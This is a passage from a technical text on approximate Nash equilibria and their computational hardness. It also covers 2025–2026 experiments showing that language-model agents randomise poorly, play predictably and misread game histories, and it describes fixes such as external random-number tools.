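Berk-Nash and analogy-based equilibria exist because they place weaker requirements on players' beliefs. Another way to weaken the requirements is to ignore small gains. In an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. If a game has no exact equilibrium, the smallest ε for which it has an approximate one measures how badly existence fails. The missing equilibrium hardly matters if this ε is tiny, but if it is large, at least one agent can always gain a lot by switching.

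The size of ε means little without the scale of the payoffs, since doubling every payoff also doubles ε. Researchers therefore usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1.

### What the duality gap measures

In a two-player zero-sum game, the duality gap gives a quick estimate of the smallest ε for which an ε-equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues proved that this ε is at least half the gap and at most the full gap.

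Suppose the row player can guarantee itself a payoff of at least L, and the column player can hold the row player's payoff to at most H. The gap is H − L.

- If both players use their safest strategies, the row player's payoff u lies between L and H. It cannot get more than H by switching, so it gains at most H − u. The column player cannot push the payoff below L, so it gains at most u − L. Neither gain exceeds H − L.
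- Now take any ε-equilibrium with payoff u. The row player cannot get more than u + ε against the column player's strategy, so H is at most u + ε. In the same way, L is at least u − ε. The gap is therefore at most 2ε.

The smallest ε thus lies between half the gap and the whole gap. These bounds hold for any family of strategies. For example, the one-weight network for rock-paper-scissors left a gap of 1/3, so whatever strategies the network and its opponent use, one of them can gain at least 1/6 by switching to another.

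### Three failures compared

In rock-paper-scissors where randomising lowers a player's payoff by c, and c is at most 1, the smallest ε is c, reached when both players mix evenly. If the amount each player loses by randomising goes to the opponent, the game becomes zero-sum with a gap of 2c, and no one's gain from switching strategies changes. The smallest ε is therefore exactly half the gap, the least that the theorem allows. In Halpern and Pass's version, c is 1, and the failure is as large as if the players could not randomise at all. For most software, c is close to zero, so the failure is also close to zero.

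In Zinkevich's game, where the column player must use the same strategy in every state, the size of the failure depends on the chance of arriving in the wrong state. If that chance is 0.1, the row player can guarantee 0.05 per round and the column player can limit its loss to 0.1, a gap of 0.05. The players come closest to an equilibrium when the column player always plays L and the row player plays U two thirds of the time. The column player then loses 0.067 per round. It could cut this loss to 0.033 by always playing R, and the row player could raise it to 0.1 by always playing U, so each could gain 0.033.

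The penalty shoot-out is much further from having an equilibrium. Its gap is 1, on payoffs that run from −1 to 3. It is easier to work with the probability of a goal, which puts the payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and makes the gap 1/4. Take the absentminded shooter, who chooses left with the same probability q both times, and let p be the probability that the goalkeeper jumps right. She scores with probability

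pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)².

The closest the players can come to an equilibrium is p = 1/2 and q = 1/√2, or about 0.707. The shooter then scores 29.3% of the time. She could raise this to 50% by always choosing left, and the goalkeeper could lower it to 8.6% by always jumping left. Either player would gain (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207, by switching alone. The forgetful shooter, who may use different probabilities for her two choices, gets no closer to an equilibrium.

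| Game | Range of payoffs | Duality gap | Smallest ε | Smallest ε as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors, randomising costs 0.01 | −1 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Zinkevich's game, wrong state 10% of the time | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.033 | 3.3% |
| Penalty shoot-out | −1 to 3 | 1 | 0.83 | 21% |
| Rock-paper-scissors without randomising | −1 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

A smaller penalty for computation reduces the failure in the first row, and more reliable transitions reduce the failure in the second. Neither change would help the shooter, who needs to remember one bit.

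### Near-equilibria with short lists of actions

An agent that can store only a limited number of strategies may be unable to play an exact equilibrium that mixes over thousands of them. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta (2003), in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, proved that it can come close with far fewer. Suppose two players have n actions each and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For every whole number k of at least

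12 ln n / ε²,

there is an ε-equilibrium in which each player chooses evenly from a list of k actions, where the same action may appear more than once. Both players also earn within ε of what they would earn in an exact equilibrium.

The proof starts from an exact equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem.

1. Draw k actions at random from each player's equilibrium mixture, and let the player choose evenly from the resulting list.
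2. Consider one action that the opponent might switch to. Its average payoff against the list is probably close to its payoff against the original mixture, and the probability of a large error falls exponentially as k grows.
3. There are n such actions for each player. Because each error probability falls exponentially, k needs to grow only with the logarithm of n for the sum of all these probabilities to be below 1. Some pair of lists therefore passes every check.

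With a million actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 16,579, less than 2% of the actions. With a billion actions, it gives only 24,868. Reducing ε increases the bound much more. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.66 million for a game with a million actions, which is more than the total number of actions, so the bound is useless there.

Short lists also reduce the need for randomness. The theorem holds for every k above the bound, so each player can use a list of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 actions and choose from it with exactly 15 fair coin tosses. A fixed number of fair coin tosses cannot produce the probability 1/3 needed in rock-paper-scissors, but 15 tosses are enough for an approximate equilibrium of any game this size. Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007) studied players with limited access to randomness and gave deterministic algorithms that find approximate equilibria with short lists.

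Players who can sign a binding agreement can use even shorter lists of actions. Lipton and colleagues showed that, for any n, lists of 5/ε² actions (500 when ε = 0.1) reproduce the payoffs of any equilibrium to within ε. These lists need not form an approximate equilibrium, because a player might gain a lot by breaking the agreement.

With more than two players, Lipton and colleagues' bound on the length of the lists grows with the square of the number of players. For ten players with a million actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 553,000. *Simple Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* (2014) improves on this by showing that, for a fixed ε, the length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of players plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

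### Approximate equilibria without randomising

Games with many deterministic agents often have an approximate equilibrium. *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) studies games whose payoffs are independent random draws. As the number of players grows, the probability that such a game has an exact equilibrium in deterministic strategies approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The probability that it has an ε-equilibrium in deterministic strategies approaches 100%, however small ε is, even if each player has only two actions.

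Near misses are common. In a game with N players and random payoffs, the expected number of exact deterministic equilibria is 1, but the expected number of near misses, where one player uses its second-best action and everyone else plays a best response, is N. A near miss is an ε-equilibrium if that one player's best and second-best payoffs differ by at most ε. If each player has two actions and payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, two payoffs lie within 0.05 of each other almost 10% of the time. Given 100 near misses, the chance that none is a 0.05-equilibrium is about 1 in 29,000.

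Real games are not drawn at random, and Pradelski and Tarbush point out that some large games have no such equilibrium. When two deterministic players play rock-paper-scissors, one of them can always gain at least 1 by switching moves, however many bystanders are added to the game. Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya found a condition for more orderly games, based on a limit to how much one player's switch can change another's payoff.

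An approximate equilibrium can also be very different from every exact one. Suppose two players use tit for tat in the earlier prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds without discounting. Defecting in the last round adds only 0.02 to a player's average payoff, so cooperation in every round is a 0.02-equilibrium. In every exact equilibrium, however, both players always defect. Pradelski and Tarbush credit Roy Radner with using approximate equilibria in 1980 to resolve this mismatch between finite and infinite games.

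### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

A developer or a learning algorithm has to find an equilibrium, and a proof that one exists may not help much. Nash's proof shows that a fixed point exists but gives no fast way to find it.

In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. For other games, computer scientists compare finding an equilibrium with a problem called End-of-Line. The problem involves a network of one-way streets in which every junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given a junction where a path starts, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist, because the path cannot go on forever in a finite network. But if each junction has a 100-bit label, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ junctions, and the network is described only by a short program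 that computes the neighbours of one junction at a time. Following the path could take about 10³⁰ steps.

PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and can be converted into End-of-Line in polynomial time. Christos Papadimitriou defined it in 1994 and showed that it includes finding an equilibrium of a two-player game. *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2026) credits the converse to two 2009 papers, one by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou and the other by Chen, Deng and Teng. These papers showed that End-of-Line can be converted into a game whose equilibrium reveals the answer. Finding an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. With three or more players, the result concerns approximate equilibria, because some small games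 with whole-number payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no program can write out in full.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for End-of-Line or proved that none exists. Such a proof would also settle the open question of P versus NP.

### How close a fast algorithm can get

Settling for an approximate equilibrium only partly reduces the difficulty. If ε must shrink in proportion to 1/n, the problem remains PPAD-complete. If ε is fixed, one can try every pair of short lists of actions, which takes about n raised to a multiple of log n steps. This is called quasi-polynomial time, and it is much faster than exponential time but still impractical. In the game with a million actions and ε = 0.1, the number of pairs to try has more than 70,000 digits.

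Polynomial-time algorithms guarantee much less. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the best guarantees for payoffs between 0 and 1. For two players, the smallest guaranteed ε fell from 0.3393 in 2008 to 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.3095 in 2026. For three players it is 1/2, and a standard method of adding players gives 2/3 for four and 3/4 for five. The shoot-out has no equilibrium, but its two players can reach an ε of 0.207. Players who rely on these algorithms in a general two-player game can end up further from equilibrium than that in the worst case.

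In 2016 the computer scientist Aviad Rubinstein proved that, for some small fixed ε, no algorithm for two-player games can do much better than the quasi-polynomial search through short lists, assuming a conjecture called PPAD-ETH. The conjecture is that End-of-Line takes close to 2ⁿ steps when the program describing the network has size n.

Deng and colleagues extended this to every fixed ε below 1, provided there are enough players. They convert a given game into a larger one in which the average payoff is always low. Unless the players' strategies in the larger game reveal an approximate equilibrium of the original, every player could earn almost 1 by switching strategies. Any method that finds even a rough equilibrium of the larger game therefore also finds a good one of the original.

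Finding strategies that are close to best responses is PPAD-hard even when a small fraction of the players are exempt from this requirement, each player has two actions, and each interacts with only three others. Earlier work showed that this follows from a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD, which OpenAI has since proved.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

PPAD-ETH takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of simple conditions, and held that it takes exponential time. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

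2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, and this exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

The results of Rubinstein and of Deng and colleagues still stand. It is easy to check whether a junction is the end of a path, so End-of-Line can be written as a 3-SAT problem, and the new algorithms solve it faster too. But PPAD-ETH has always allowed the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of a power of log n, and the new algorithms reduce it by a smaller factor. Deng and colleagues therefore conclude that the refutation does not directly contradict PPAD-ETH.

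Other lower bounds relied on ETH itself, so their current proofs no longer establish them. These bounds concern approximate equilibria with an additional property, such as a total payoff close to the highest possible. Brunner and colleagues show how to repair many results of this kind by replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis states that for any fixed δ above zero, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2 to the power L¹⁻ᵟ steps. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

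Brunner and colleagues' method appears to apply to equilibria, although they do not use them as an example. The original proofs turn a 3-SAT problem of size s into a game with about 2 to the power √s actions. A polynomial-time algorithm for the game would then solve 3-SAT in roughly 2 to the power √s steps, which the older hypothesis also rules out. The bound of about n to the power log n becomes n to the power (log n)¹⁻ᵟ, for any δ above zero.

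The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) makes no practical difference to finding equilibria. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Finding a Nash equilibrium also remains PPAD-complete, because the proof does not assume ETH.

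### Why correlated equilibria are easier

Finding a correlated equilibrium, in which players follow a mediator's private advice, is much easier. The unknowns are the probabilities with which the mediator picks each combination of actions. For each player and each pair of actions a and b, the player must not gain on average by playing b whenever the mediator recommends a. Each condition is a linear inequality, so linear programming can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has nine unknown probabilities and twelve such inequalities.

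A Nash equilibrium must satisfy the same inequalities, but its players must also choose independently, so the probability of each combination is the product of the players' own probabilities. Because of these products, the problem is non-linear and the average of two Nash equilibria may not be a Nash equilibrium. In Bach or Stravinsky, a mediator can toss a coin to pick a concert and send both players to it. Each then earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise independently.

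The number of combinations of actions still grows exponentially with the number of players. With two actions each, ten players have 1,024 combinations and 100 players have about 10³⁰, so a method for large groups must avoid listing them all. *Simple Approximate Equilibria in Large Games* shows that random sampling efficiently finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium that requires only a short list of combinations. In this type of equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator's advice before they see it. For correlated equilibria, sampling may produce a list as long as the number of actions. Finding the exact correlated equilibrium with the shortest list is NP-hard, even in two-player zero-sum games.

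The mediator must also recommend something a limited agent can carry out. For example, advice about where to aim helps the forgetful shooter only if she still remembers it when she kicks.

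## How limited current AI agents are in strategic play

A mixed strategy, a short list of actions or a mediator's advice helps an agent only if the agent can carry it out. Recent tests of this ability mostly use language models, because researchers can have a model play the same game thousands of times and count its choices.

### Choosing at random

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a variant of matching pennies. The table shows the prizes as multiples of a base prize, with Row's prize first. The number k is 2, 4 or 8.

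| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

At equilibrium, Row has to make Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column's prizes do not depend on k, so Row plays Top half the time whatever k is. Column keeps Row indifferent by playing Left with probability 1/k. A Row player that chooses Top more often as k grows is therefore responding to the size of its own prize and ignoring the need to be unpredictable.

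Foster tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three open-weight ones (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), but not the largest models from the same companies. When they reasoned before answering, all six chose according to the prize. When k was 8, they chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time, about as often as people did in an earlier experiment.

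A Column player who knows this will play Right. If Row plays Top with probability t, Right earns Column 1 + t on average, compared with 1.5 at equilibrium. When t is 0.95, Column earns 1.95, which is 30% more than at equilibrium, and Row earns 1.05 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1.875.

The models could usually solve the game. Foster read a random sample of their explanations. In all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly, then gave a reason for choosing one action. In one, the model wrote that a player at equilibrium would flip a coin, but that it had to pick something. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reported the same behavior in earlier models playing another version of the game.

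This reasoning makes some sense in a single game, since a player at a mixed equilibrium loses nothing by choosing one action from its mixture if its opponent cannot guess the reason for the choice. But copies of a model tend to choose for the same reason. For 65 of 72 versions of Row's prompt with k at 4 or 8, Gemma 4 chose Top in all 40 replies, so an opponent who has seen a few of those replies can predict the rest.

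When the payoffs favour neither action, the order in which the prompt lists the actions determines the choice. With k at 2, Gemma 4 as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. It still chose each action 50% of the time overall, but only because Foster listed each one first in half the prompts. Average frequencies can therefore hide completely predictable play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that play can look close to equilibrium while opponents systematically exploit it.

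### From frequencies to losses

Models also fail to randomize correctly when they are given the probabilities. Foster asked six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability. When the probabilities were unequal, four of the models chose the more likely letter every time they reasoned, and the other two did so almost every time. When both probabilities were 1/2, the models chose the letter named first in the instruction between 51% (Gemini) and 90% (Nemotron) of the time. Gemini's 51% was an average of 35% and 67%, depending on the order in which the prompt listed the letters.

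If a model plays rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, an opponent who knows these frequencies can gain the largest of r − s, p − r and s − p per round on average. In ordinary matching pennies with a stake of 1, the opponent can gain the difference between the model's frequencies of heads and tails. Nemotron, which chose one side 90% of the time, would lose about 0.8 per round to such an opponent.

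Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked a model for a fair coin flip 200 times. It answered heads 85% of the time, which would lose 0.7 per round to an opponent who always guessed heads. A model that played rock 85% of the time, and split the rest evenly between paper and scissors, would lose 0.775 per round to an opponent who always played paper. Always playing rock would lose 1, so this much randomness protects a player very little. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the same model answered 42 in 78% of trials. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

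Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, appears to make models more predictable. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 pairs of models before and after this training, and in every pair the tuned model chose random numbers less evenly. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see their move probabilities. The models with further training were more predictable than the base models, especially after a win or a tie.

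### Whether successive choices are independent

A player in a repeated game also needs each choice to be independent of the last. Foster had the models make ten decisions in a row and showed them their earlier choices. With both probabilities at 1/2, five of the six models now chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bets on a switch would win that often and gain 0.6 to 0.98 per round on average. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas fair coin tosses would produce that split only about a quarter of the time.

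Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found another kind of dependence in six older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. The models played rock-paper-scissors against each other in runs of 50 rounds. In 63 of 126 runs, a model's next move depended significantly on whether it had just won, lost or tied. The same was true of 36 of 90 people.

Meanwhile, models have become better at finding such patterns in their opponents' play. One of Zheng and colleagues' bots repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move that its last one beats. On average, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost against this bot, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B over 300 rounds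 against each of 15 bots. The strongest of these models won more often than people and could beat more complex bots. A model that plays in regular patterns is therefore increasingly likely to meet an opponent that can detect them.

### Leaving the draw to something else

Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to use it. When the probabilities were stated, they used it almost every time. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3, about what perfect randomisation would produce in samples of this size.

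In the game itself, the benefit depended on how often a model used the tool. The table shows the models' choices as Row when k = 8, and how much Column could earn above its equilibrium payoff by always playing Right.

| Model | Decisions using the tool | Top, no tool | Top, tool available | Column's gain, no tool | Column's gain, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 30% | 3% |
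| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 96.9% | 52.8% | 31% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 97.5% | 58.3% | 32% | 6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99.4% | 73.7% | 33% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 33% | 33% |

Foster estimated the opponent's gain over both roles and all values of k, using half of each model's replies to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure the result. With the tool available, the opponent gained between 4% and 14% against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron, which mixed well as Row but not as Column. The opponent made no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

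A developer can have the model output a probability for each action and use ordinary software to draw the action, so that the model doesn't make the final choice. For a game with a few actions, this makes the agent's strategy set convex except for tiny rounding errors, and Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium. The model may still output the wrong probabilities, but in that case the equilibrium exists and the agent has failed to find it.

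A model without a tool can produce some of the randomness itself. In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the model first writes a string of random characters and then derives its choice from it. For three options, it might add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by 3 and use the remainder. Each character may be far from random, but the biases largely cancel out in the sum. Suppose the characters are independent, and each one's code leaves a remainder of 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. Misaki and Akiba's bound then implies that with ten characters, the choice is within about 0.00001 of an even mixture.

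Misaki and Akiba tested this method on five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. For an even choice among three options, as in rock-paper-scissors, it reduced a standard measure of error by 85% to 98%. The model has to write a new string for each round, and the opponent must not see it. Foster's newer models had the tool instead, so we can't tell from that experiment whether they would do as well with a string.

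### What more reasoning buys

Developers usually limit a model's reasoning by capping the number of tokens (pieces of text) it writes before answering. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) measured the effect of this limit in tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Optimal moves | Tokens per move |
|---|---|---|---|
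| GPT-5 nano | Low | 73.1% | 1,055 |
| GPT-5 nano | Medium | 84.3% | 3,527 |
| GPT-5 nano | High | 88.0% | 7,248 |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 75.8% | 351 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 88.7% | 763 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 92.2% | 1,899 |

Returns on extra effort diminish quickly. GPT-5 mini uses about 32 more tokens for each extra percentage point of optimal moves between low and medium effort, but about 325 between medium and high. The improvement from medium to high is also uncertain, since the confidence intervals overlap. If a developer pays for tokens, medium effort may well be the best choice, much as declining to answer was the best choice when testing whether a number was prime took too much computation.

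Even 92% is low, because the game has only a few thousand positions and a short conventional program can play it perfectly. If mistakes were independent, GPT-5 mini would play four optimal moves in a row 72% of the time at high effort and 33% at low effort. Both models are small and date from 2025, so larger or newer models may do better.

In more complicated games, expense can limit what researchers can test. *PokerSkill* (2026) gave models a library of written poker advice and had them play at least 5,000 hands each. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting cost about $0.30 per hand, or roughly $1,500 for 5,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost about $0.07 per hand, or roughly $350. In *Avalon*, a game of hidden roles, *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) recorded that GPT-5.1 reasoned for 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort and 107 seconds at high effort.

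Giving a model part of the solution can take fewer tokens than having it reason for longer. *SAGE* (2026) describes an agent that starts from an equilibrium strategy and adapts it to the opponent. In all three games tested, with a budget of around 10,000 tokens, it earned the highest average payoff of the methods compared. It used about 15% as many tokens for strategic planning as one earlier agent and 2% as many as another. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, advice from a small trained program improved both the play and the token efficiency of most leading models.

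More reasoning does not help a model randomise. When Foster let Qwen3.8 reason about a stated probability, its average error rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points because it chose the more likely letter every time. Giving the model a single random number fixes this, but a larger token budget would not.

### How many steps ahead

Another way to measure reasoning is to count the steps a player takes in predicting what the others will do. In a beauty contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to guess at random, which game theorists call a level 1 player, names 33, or two thirds of 50. A level 2 player expects everyone else to name 33 and so names about 22, and so on for higher levels. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, which no player reaches in a finite number of these steps.

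*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models name lower numbers. But a lower number is not always better, because if everyone else in a large group names 33, the best choice is about 22.

Foster's results suggest that a model's level of strategic reasoning can depend on its role. As Row, Gemini expected Column to choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile, which fits a level-1 player. As Column, it expected Row to go for the large prize and chose Right, which fits level 2. These beliefs are inconsistent, because Row should choose Bottom if Column players choose Right.

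Matching pennies cannot reveal a player's level of reasoning beyond a certain point because the choices repeat. A level-3 Row player, expecting Right, would choose Bottom. A level-4 Column player would respond with Left, and a level-5 Row player would choose Top, as a level-1 Row player would. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that many games used to measure depth of reasoning have a similar limit, and proposes games in which each level up to a chosen maximum leads to a different action.

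### Memory and keeping track of the game

A language model's memory is limited to the text in its context window, but in simple repeated games, models make mistakes long before they fill it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested seven model configurations, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models saw between 100 and 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and had to identify each player's strategy from a list. Some players drew their moves from fixed probabilities, and others followed a rule based on earlier moves.

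Longer histories did not help and often made the models' answers worse, even though they all fit in the context window. A standard statistical method, which chooses the strategy that makes the observed moves most likely, was right every time. The histories therefore contained enough information to identify the strategy, but the models failed to extract it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also gave four model configurations the correct history and asked for the next move. DeepSeek's reasoning mode was right 93.3% of the time, GPT-5 82.5%, GPT-5 mini 54.2% and DeepSeek's ordinary chat mode 52.5%. Random guessing among three moves would be right a third of the time. Rules that depended on more of the history were harder, and in a related one-player task the models struggled even when the prompt stated the rule. A simple program that counted how often each move followed each pattern remained fairly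 accurate.

A player in a Berk-Nash equilibrium can also have a faulty picture of its opponent, but its belief is the best fit among the models it considers. The AI models in this experiment often missed the best fit, so even this weaker equilibrium concept may not describe them. A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software keep the statistics and pass the result to the AI model.

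*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) examined language models' explanations of their play in Leduc hold'em and limit Texas hold'em. The models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game and sometimes chose an action that contradicted their own reasoning. Larger models made fewer of these errors but still made some. Another language model graded the explanations, so the scores depend partly on its judgement.

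In Foster's game, every decision began in a new conversation, so each reply came from a copy of the model with no memory of the others. The copies still coordinated by accident because they tended to choose the same action. If copies repeatedly face the same kind of opponent, each needs its own random number so that past choices do not reveal the next one. But copies that control different moves of a single player, such as the forgetful shooter's two choices, need to share a number. A developer can use the same random-number tool in both cases by controlling which copies see which draw.

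### A theorem on learning to play an equilibrium

Agents that play each other repeatedly might overcome some of these limitations by learning. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gives conditions under which language models approach equilibrium play without special training. The theorem covers infinitely repeated games with discounted payoffs, in which all players see every past action. In Kang's main model, each agent does the following.

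1. It starts with a finite menu of strategies that its opponent might be using, and a probability for each.
2. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes the opponent's actions.
3. It draws one strategy from the menu according to the current probabilities and plays a best response to that strategy, as if it were certain.

This resembles the Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues used. Kang argues that it suits language models better than exact optimisation because they generate answers by sampling.

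An agent that guesses the opponent's strategy by drawing once from its beliefs, instead of weighing all of them, loses little once it is nearly sure of that strategy. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from those beliefs would differ. For two possible strategies, this bound is 0.18 if the agent gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 if it gives them 99% and 1%.

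Kang proves that, for any ε above zero, play almost surely reaches a round after which it stays within ε of some ε-equilibrium of the rest of the game. The distance measures differences in the probabilities of future actions, with most weight on the next few rounds. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players approach or how long they take.

The result rests on four main assumptions.

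- At least one player has a fixed action that, even after the others choose their best replies to it, earns at least the lowest payoff to which they could hold that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting meets this condition. In rock-paper-scissors no action does, since the best reply to any fixed move beats it.
- The models update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires.
- The opponent's true strategy is on the menu, and the evidence eventually rules out every other strategy on it that would call for a different response.
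- The agents carry out the plans that they select.

Kang also considers agents that predict only the opponent's next action and reply to it. If all players choose their replies deterministically and learn to predict each other, they eventually play an equilibrium of the single-round game. Two such players therefore can't both learn to predict each other in rock-paper-scissors, because it has no equilibrium in which players act deterministically.

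Kang tested Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five games, including Bach or Stravinsky, the prisoner's dilemma and a market in which sellers can cheat on quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 3/4 after each round. Kang ran every game 20 times with each method and scored rounds 190 to 200. The table shows how often play matched an equilibrium, as a range across the five games.

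| Test | Model without reasoning | Predict the next action, then reply | Kang's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| A particular cooperative equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A particular cooperative equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

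In the tests of cooperation, Kang described the cooperative strategy in the prompt and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The results therefore show that Kang's method can sustain cooperation, but not that the agents would discover it on their own. The language model also only named the opponent's likely strategy, and a separate program then simulated possible replies and chose the best. Kang switched off reasoning in the plain version of the model, so the comparison does not show how an ordinary reasoning model would play.

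The weakest assumption is that the opponent's true strategy is on the menu. Kang treats an opponent's whole learning procedure as one strategy that maps every history to an action, so even an opponent that keeps learning has a fixed strategy. This is consistent, but the menu must then contain that procedure. Kang verified the assumption only for menus of simple deterministic strategies, whereas the opponent is another agent that draws from its own menu. Ensuring that the menu includes such an opponent is the grain-of-truth problem, which Leike and colleagues needed a reflective oracle to solve.

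The results of Wang, Wang and colleagues also cast doubt on the assumption of Bayesian learning, since a Bayesian learner with the true strategy on its list should improve with more evidence. The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Kang's agents used a different model and had an easier task, in which a single unexpected action was enough to rule out a wrong strategy. Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem does not apply to games such as matching pennies, where randomisation is essential and Foster's models were easiest to exploit.

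### Limitations and repairs

The table pairs each limitation with its measured size, the condition for an equilibrium that it threatens and the cheapest repair.

| Limitation | Measured size | Condition it threatens | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot randomise unaided | Top 95–99.7% of the time instead of 50% | Convex strategy set | Let software draw the action from stated probabilities |
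| Successive choices depend on each other | Five of six models switch letters in 80–99% of consecutive decisions | Convex strategy set in repeated play, since independent mixtures are missing | Draw a new random number each round |
| Limited reasoning | GPT-5 mini finds 76% of optimal moves in tic-tac-toe at low effort and 92% at high effort | Players choose exact best responses | Supply a precomputed strategy or a small trained program |
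| Reasoning costs money | High effort takes five to seven times as many tokens as low effort | Payoff linear in one's own mixture, if randomising itself takes extra tokens | Make the random draw outside the model |
| Copies do not share memory | No direct measure of the loss; Gemma 4's copies all agreed on 65 of 72 prompts | Payoff concave in one's own strategy, when copies make different moves for one player | Give those copies the same random number |
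| Misreads the history of play | Next move right 52.5–93.3% of the time | Best responses to correct beliefs | Let software track the game and the opponent's statistics |
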